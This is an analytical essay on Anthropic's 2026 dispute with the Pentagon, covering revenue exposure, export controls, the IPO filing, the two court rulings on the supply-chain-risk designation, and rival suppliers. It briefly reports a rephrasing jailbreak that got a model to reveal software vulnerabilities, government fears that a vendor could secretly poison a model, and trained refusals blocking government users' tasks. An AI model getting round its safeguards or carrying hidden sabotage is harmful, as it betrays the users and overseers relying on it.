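Losing its federal contracts would hurt a frontier AI company less than losing its other customers that have federal contracts. On February 27, 2026, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." The announcement came about 90 minutes after Trump's order to federal agencies, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in support of Anthropic.

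The formal supply-chain-risk designation that followed was much narrower. It applied to what contractors used in their Pentagon work, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised that they could still use Anthropic's products in other work. Anthropic told its customers the same.

How much revenue Anthropic could lose depends on which version customers believe. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

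| | Amount per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $68 billion | Disclosed quarterly revenue, multiplied by four |
| The Pentagon's 2025 award | Up to $100 million | Disclosed ceiling of $200 million over two years |
| All direct federal revenue | $500 million | Assumed |
| Revenue from companies with federal contracts | $23 billion | Assumes one-third of total revenue |
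| The part of that revenue tied to federal work | $1.1 billion | Assumes 5 percent of contractors' spending |

On these assumptions, direct federal sales are less than 1 percent of revenue. The designation as written would put another $1.1 billion at risk, and Hegseth's version would put $23 billion at risk, or about 45 times the direct sales. The one-third assumption could easily be wrong, but even if federal contractors provided only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, losing them would cost almost 14 times as much as losing the direct federal sales. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reported that Anthropic said it could lose billions.

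The estimate leaves out cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military, supply computers to Anthropic, and offer its models to their own customers. If they had followed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic might have been unable to serve anyone.

The damage fell somewhere between the narrow and broad versions of the rule. TechNet and other trade groups told the court in April that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some contractors faced re-engineering their products. The contractors did not know how to treat products that Claude had helped create. A software company whose engineers use Claude on code for both the Pentagon and a bank may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether. A narrow rule can therefore have some of the effect of a broad one, and a court ruling months later may not bring the customer back.

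Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, enough to replace $23 billion of lost annual revenue for more than five years. But Rijo reported that it had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to meet commitments of that size, so it may be less able to wait out an administration than its cash reserves suggest.

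### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025, the Trump administration turned a subsidy for Intel, the American chipmaker, into part-ownership of the company. Intel had not yet received billions of dollars that the Biden administration had awarded it under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided grants for chip factories. On August 7, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over ties to Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House four days later. On August 22, Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares, a stake of just under 10 percent, for $8.9 billion.

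All of this money had already been awarded to Intel, about $5.7 billion through the unpaid grants and $3.2 billion through a program to make secure chips for the military. The government paid $20.47 a share, below the market price. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

The federal government's stake in Intel gives it little formal control, since it has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its influence comes from being Intel's shareholder, customer and regulator at the same time. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its foreign sales, which made up 76 percent of its revenue in 2024, and make it harder to get grants from other governments.

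The Intel deal shows how much an administration can get by withholding money a company is counting on, though it was not punishment for a refusal, since Intel had not refused to help with surveillance or anything similar. The Commerce Department used the same law again in December 2025, when it made a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking, in return for equity.

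Frontier AI companies don't have large unpaid grants for the government to convert into shares, so an administration that wanted a stake in one would have to offer or threaten to withhold something else, such as a contract or an export license. A stake on Intel's terms would make it normal for the White House to discuss the company's business with its executives, though it would not entitle a president to a model without safeguards. Taxpayers would also lose money whenever the president punished the company, which might make a president slightly more careful.

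### Export licenses, from Nvidia's chips to Anthropic's models

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and it needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell its better ones to China. In April 2025 the department began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The administration relented that summer, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips licensed for China. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent.

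The legal basis for these payments was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. In January 2026 the administration tried to avoid both problems with a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States before going abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and the new licensing rules required chips bound for China to be tested in the United States. The government could therefore collect its share as an import tax.

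Nvidia was the company best placed to challenge the original payments, but it had little reason to, because keeping 85 percent of the revenue was better than keeping none. The government can use a license as a bargaining tool by starting with a ban that a court is unlikely to overturn, then offering an exception on terms, financial or otherwise, that it might not have been able to impose directly. AI companies need the same kind of license to put advanced chips in data centers in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and an official who wanted a concession could leave an application pending.

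In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls on AI models, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, Anthropic announced that it would take them offline. The company disabled them for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

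The evidence that this was retaliation is weak. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities, and had told the White House. It also reports that Anthropic called the flaw minor and that dozens of security executives publicly supported the company. However, Hegseth celebrated by posting that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever," which weakens the case that the decision was impartial.

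Whatever its motive, the order stopped sales of a company's best products within days. No other power in the table could do that as directly. Every model has security flaws, so an administration that wanted to punish a refusal could wait for one to surface and cite it as the reason for an order. A judge would find it hard to say that national security did not justify that order.

### The risks of a public listing

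The government has another opportunity to pressure a company that wants to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and applied to list on the Nasdaq.

By law, a company's registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing. Companies usually waive this deadline so they have time to set a price and answer the SEC's questions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, includes the standard waiver, so the company must normally wait for the SEC to declare the statement effective. Officials could delay the sale by asking more questions. If Anthropic withdrew its waiver and let the 20 days run, the SEC could try to stop the sale by alleging that the filing was misleading, and few banks would want to sell the shares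 during that dispute. There is no public evidence that the SEC has delayed Anthropic's offering for political reasons.

In the filing, Anthropic also had to describe its conflict with the government to prospective investors. It warned that officials could target it selectively because of its political activity and public positions, including through investigations, licensing restrictions and action against its employees' visas. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, the company told investors that the Pentagon dispute could harm its reputation however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Nolan counts possible nationalization among the political risks that stood out. Other risks in the filing include a return of the export controls and antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's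 deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. The filing also lists future orders that limit which China-linked customers Anthropic may serve, according to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*.

Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so its lawyers include almost everything, and investors should not read such a list as a forecast. Anthropic's warnings take up about 94 pages. The passages on the supply-chain dispute and the export controls are more informative because they describe things that have already happened. Despite the prospect of a listing, Anthropic also said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy, Stanciuc reported.

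A federal ban on an AI company could also hurt businesses that build on its models. Figma, which makes design software, built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. In May it told investors that it could lose government sales if agencies banned Anthropic and it found no suitable replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). That gives companies like Figma a reason to find another model before any ban takes effect. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also discussed the value of strong relationships in its own IPO filing, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026).

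A president can lower the price of a publicly traded company's shares with a single post. In September, Trump mocked Amodei on social media as a "perfect little angel." Anthropic had no public share price then, but after a listing, employees paid in shares could see the same day how much a similar post had cost them.

### What the government stands to lose

The government also needs these companies, which gives them some bargaining power. The military was using Claude in operations in Iran when the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, and replacing it took time. Palantir, a large defense contractor that sells data-analysis software, said in March that it would keep using Claude, according to *AI, at a Crossroads*. The paper argues that the penalty may have hurt the Pentagon more than Anthropic.

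That view was reasonable in the spring, but the Pentagon then became less dependent on Anthropic. Roytburg reported that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on a single provider. Up to a third of the work still used Claude more than three months after the dispute began, so a sudden cutoff would have been disruptive. But Anthropic lost bargaining power each month as the Pentagon gained alternatives, so a company that plans to refuse a demand has the most power before the government starts replacing it.

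Penalties can also damage things the administration wants. When Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline, companies that used them to find flaws in their own software lost a defensive tool. Roytburg quotes the analyst David Linthicum, who thought OpenAI might become more hesitant to release its next model and foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. Customers in allied countries had particular reason to worry, since a US order had cut them off from a product overnight. The trade groups supporting Anthropic warned that technology companies might decide selling to the government was not worth the risk, which would leave agencies with fewer and probably worse products.

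Investors are another constraint on the government. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion by June, and more than half of Amazon's record quarterly profit came from its investment in the company. An order that ruined Anthropic would therefore hurt Amazon's shareholders, many of whom have no interest in a dispute over military contracts. Investors' exposure probably protects a large AI company better against destruction than against smaller penalties, which may barely affect the market.

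An administration can also choose penalties that don't disrupt its own use of the company's AI. An FTC investigation or visa delays for a dozen researchers would hurt the company, but military analysts could keep using its model.

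## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the court rulings

On February 26, 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the government began to penalize the company the next day. A federal judge in California ruled in August that most of the penalties were illegal. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld one of the penalties, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. The two rulings are the best evidence yet of how much the law protects an AI company that turns the government down as a customer.

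### The negotiations

Anthropic already had limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare when the Pentagon granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a 2025 award worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

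The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

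Amodei's arguments in these emails were mostly practical. He wrote that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address," and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

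The two sides also argued in public. Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI in January and discussed them with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He did not suggest that Anthropic's models were unsafe or insecure. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act.

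Amodei replied in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. Hegseth then posted his own order for the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

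Civilian agencies obeyed within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The National Nuclear Security Administration later issued stop-work orders.

The Pentagon produced its written reasons after the announcement. Michael completed a four-page memo on Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two laws, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

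The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newest technology. On April 7, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, the company announced that it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. News outlets reported around then that NASA and the NSA had begun using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk about six weeks earlier.

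### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael gave two kinds of reasons in his memo. The first was technical. He wrote that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party."

The second concerned Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the risk had been "potentially manageable" at first but grew during the negotiations. By his account, Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in military operations, then used the talks for its own public relations and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also wrote that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

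The technical argument did not last, because Anthropic has no access to the models it delivers. The government's lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The complaint about an approval role had some basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to making an operation depend on reaching a supplier by phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

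In court, the government added another reason for the designation, an internal memo in which Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The Information published the memo on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it could have been one of his reasons only if he had seen it earlier, and nothing in the record suggested he had.

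### What Anthropic said it would lose

Anthropic told Lin's court that the penalties could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers with Pentagon-related work. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if the penalties remained in place. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express fear or confusion. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in military operations.

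Most of these losses never happened, because Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking the penalties, on March 26. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the designation had done little harm, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. She was right that the growth did not show the penalties were harmless, but it also leaves Anthropic's estimate of its losses untested. The company was under the full penalties for only four weeks, so its survival is little evidence that it could have withstood them for four years.

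### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. Both let the government exclude a supplier to reduce supply-chain risk, but they define that risk differently. Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the newer law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
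| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Agencies' information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The Pentagon can limit what it discloses | Required beforehand, except when an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
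| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on August 27 | Anthropic lost on September 25 |

Under either law, the official must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

The history of the 2010 law suggests that Congress was thinking of spies and saboteurs. A Senate report described the danger of counterfeit or malicious code in military systems, and the Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Anthropic argued that the 2018 law had the same purpose, while the government relied on that law's broader wording.

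### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision on the written record without a trial, on most of its claims.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, even if the company has no right to a government contract. To make a retaliation claim, the company has to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. If it does, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

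The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using AI, which concerns the public and not just the two parties. She cited *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognized that a union's negotiations with a state can involve matters of great public concern. The government did not dispute that the penalties would deter others from speaking.

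Lin relied heavily on what officials had written to assess their motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael's memo repeatedly cited the company's public statements as a reason not to trust it. Lin wrote that announcing the punishment on social media before making the required findings made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

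The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even if the company had not publicized its refusal. Lin was not persuaded, because the same limits had been in place for two years and nobody had called them one until the dispute became public. She also pointed to a filing in which the government said the risk of tampering existed "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's term.

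Courts usually give the government more freedom when it is dealing with its contractors. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court applied to contractors a test it had developed for public employees, which weighs their right to speak against the government's interest in doing its work well. Lin held that this test did not apply because the government had done far more than end a contract. It had banned Anthropic from every agency and ordered private companies to stop dealing with it, which went beyond what a customer could do and relied on the government's power to govern. She thought Anthropic would also win under the *Umbehr* test, but a president who only cancels a contract would have a better chance under it.

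Due process generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right. Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a threat and ended its right to compete for federal work, but the company learned the factual basis for these actions only after it sued. Lin thought earlier notice would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to deployed models.

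Lin read the 2010 law to cover covert sabotage. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records did not show that it had considered less intrusive measures, although Anthropic was offering to help remove Claude. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

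Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She also ruled against Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban, but Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that President Trump had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. The company had cited a few procurement laws in passing, which she found was not enough to show that he lacked constitutional authority. Anthropic also lost one of its claims against five agencies that had taken only preliminary steps, and all its claims against several that had done nothing. The loss on presidential power could matter in a later dispute. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliatory and came without notice, so a similar order that followed a fair process and contained no insults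 would be harder to challenge.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer had supported the government in the other case, where this argument was more successful.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already indicated that it would be less sympathetic on April 8, when it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed this "relatively contained risk" to one company against having judges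 manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law.

The majority gave three main reasons. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. More than once, these had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. And a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

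This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memo. A trained refusal could disrupt an operation without outside interference, so Lin's finding about access does not resolve that concern. But the examples are weak. The known refusals involved the CDC's use of the commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation. The Pentagon also has a chance to discover refusals in advance through its own tests.

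At the oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Those are reasons to be careful with any AI model, but they do not explain why the Pentagon should exclude Anthropic's in particular.

### The meaning of "manipulate"

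The case depended largely on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that these are all hostile acts.

The majority used broader dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a company that openly trains its model to refuse a task is manipulating the model to deny a use of it. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," so the company's reasons are irrelevant.

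Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone, according to CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic. She concluded that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who subvert products through deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

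Henderson's reading fits the statute better. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" describe hostile acts, and a general phrase at the end of a list usually covers things of the same kind. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 but "any person" in 2018, evidently to cover more people. That change does not imply that the newer law covers more kinds of behavior. For example, the law would cover an American employee who secretly plants malicious code, even if an openly stated contract term does not count as manipulation.

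The majority's reading could apply to every frontier AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. It fits OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon even better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI says it can use its safety stack to block forbidden uses after delivery. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a company was necessary, but the court deferred heavily to its judgment on that. An administration could therefore leave most suppliers alone and designate only the one that had refused it something.

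The ruling may also affect business that it does not legally cover. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### Public criticism and refusing a term

The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit rejected the due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The court rejected the First Amendment claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term," not because of the company's support for AI regulation. It treated the refusal as business conduct that the First Amendment does not protect.

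Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed mainly about why the government had acted. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had raised that question in March, soon after Anthropic sued. Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism of the government but did not hold that a supplier has a constitutional right to keep a contract on its own terms. The D.C. Circuit did not hold that the government may punish critics.

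There is good evidence that the refusal itself helped cause the designation. Two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth issued an ultimatum that let Anthropic avoid the designation by accepting the term. Michael's March 4 email also supports this view. Lin used it to show that Michael did not really fear sabotage, but it also suggests that the Pentagon still cared about the contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the court's April order, which called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation.

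But anger at Anthropic's public stance best explains why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude and why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated work. A disagreement over the terms of a military contract does not explain those orders. Lin was reviewing them along with the designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Most plausibly, the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems because of the refusal, and officials targeted the rest of Anthropic's business because the company had defied them publicly.

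Neither court required the government to keep buying from Anthropic. Lin's preliminary injunction expressly let the Pentagon switch to another supplier by lawful means, and her final ruling left agencies free to end their contracts lawfully. Even a complete victory would therefore not have protected Anthropic's sales to the Pentagon, only its other customers and its right to compete for federal work.

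### What a company that refuses quietly could claim

Suppose an AI company refuses to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic surveillance but does not tell the press, and the Pentagon lets the company's contract expire. The company would have almost no legal claim, since the government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers. If the government ended the contract early, the company might recover some money, but federal contracts commonly let an agency end them for its own convenience.

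A company that refused quietly could argue that the government retaliated against it for explaining its reasons during the negotiations. Lin's ruling offers some support, because she counted Anthropic's private explanations of its limits as protected speech along with its public ones. But it would be hard to prove that officials acted because of the explanation and not because of the refusal. Anthropic had two angry social media posts and a memo complaining about the press as evidence, while a company that refused quietly would probably have only a polite letter saying that the department's needs had changed. Qwest's former chief executive had the same problem with his claim about lost NSA contracts.

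A due-process claim would also be weak, because a contract that expires quietly does not damage the company's reputation. The company would have better arguments if the government did more than stop buying:

- **If the Pentagon used the 2010 law**, the company could say that it was not an adversary. Lin's interpretation would help, although other courts do not have to follow it.
- **If an agency used the 2018 law**, the company would have to sue in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority's reading of "manipulate" would probably defeat its main argument. It could still object that the agency had failed to give proper notice or make the required findings.
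- **If officials told contractors to drop the company altogether**, it could challenge the order as Anthropic did, without having to prove that anyone was punishing its speech.

A company that expects to be punished therefore has a legal reason to refuse in public. But publicity also makes it harder for officials to back down, which is a practical reason to stay quiet. Michael cited Anthropic's press statements as evidence that the risk had grown.

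A company that receives a secret surveillance order or learns about a classified program cannot legally explain its refusal to the public. Such a company would find retaliation hardest to prove in the cases that a president had most reason to hide.

### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases is a small sample, but Henderson's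 dissent gives the other judges a clear alternative to the majority's reading.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when Lin issued her final ruling in August. The appeal covers only the preliminary injunction, so the government would have to challenge the final ruling separately.

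While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. It cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, and civilian agencies cannot rely on Trump's February order to refuse to do business with Anthropic.

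## Rival suppliers, employees and owners

The courts protected much of Anthropic's other business, but they left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies, which it did. How much one company's refusal matters depends on how many others can do the same job, and on the employees, directors, investors and customers who influence what each company decides.

### Eight agreements in nine weeks

xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms when Anthropic refused them. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion on February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal for the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported. Google followed in April. On May 1, nine weeks after the exclusion, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They would supply AI for "lawful operational use" on networks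 that hold secret and more highly classified data, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of these companies had not finished negotiating their contracts, and that the Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay or when the models would be available. Only three of the eight, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were direct substitutes for Claude's maker. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mostly contribute cloud computing, and Nvidia is mainly a chip designer. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had yet to release a model, as Warren pointed out in July.

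Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on the day of the announcement that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner." He was right, and even a department with no intention of misusing AI would want several suppliers. But having several makes any one supplier's refusal easier to ignore. Warren also cited a report that officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" term.

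### How long it took to replace Claude

In early March, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In early June, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On September 10, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). According to 정 (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026), the Pentagon missed its deadline because so many systems contained Claude.

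Seven months is a long time to replace a supplier, but the most sensitive work moved to a new one early. Capital Brief reported that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing intelligence, which was helping to choose and rank targets in Iran. Michael said in September that Maven had switched from Claude "months ago."

It is less clear whether the new models are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had a motive to praise the replacements. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed missing features, such as AI agents and access to email, so the comparison doesn't show that the Pentagon chose worse models.

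Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI, because the department kept using Claude while it installed the alternatives. Anthropic refused to permit two uses of Claude, and other companies were already offering broader terms. A president who wanted to use AI for surveillance before an election might run out of time if every system had to switch suppliers first, but a single new surveillance project could start with a different supplier much sooner.

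The government was less willing to do without Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on May 1, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment." The NSA was reportedly already using it. Anthropic had more bargaining power with a model that its rivals could not match.

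### Models that nobody can withhold

Michael described the Pentagon's use of open-source suppliers as a new effort. In AI, "open source" often means open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to use.

A developer that stops publishing models cannot take back those it has already published. It can restrict their use through a license, but such limits are hard to enforce. Meta's license for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one for military intelligence. An American agency would find it even easier to adapt a model, since it could use its own secure computers and hire contractors to do the fine-tuning.

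The best open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. This gap matters for finding software vulnerabilities or planning a complicated operation, but much less for routine surveillance work.

### How quickly extra suppliers weaken a refusal

Suppose that *n* suppliers could each meet a government demand, and that each would independently refuse with probability *p*. The demand fails only if all of them refuse, so the government gets what it wants with probability 1 − *pⁿ*.

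| Number of suppliers | Each refuses 50% of the time | Each refuses 80% of the time | Each refuses 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% | 19% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 87% | 37% |

The percentages in the table are the government's chances of success. The case with four suppliers could represent Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the case with nine could represent Anthropic and the eight companies in the May announcement. Nine is too many for a task that needs a frontier model, but it may be too few for an easy one.

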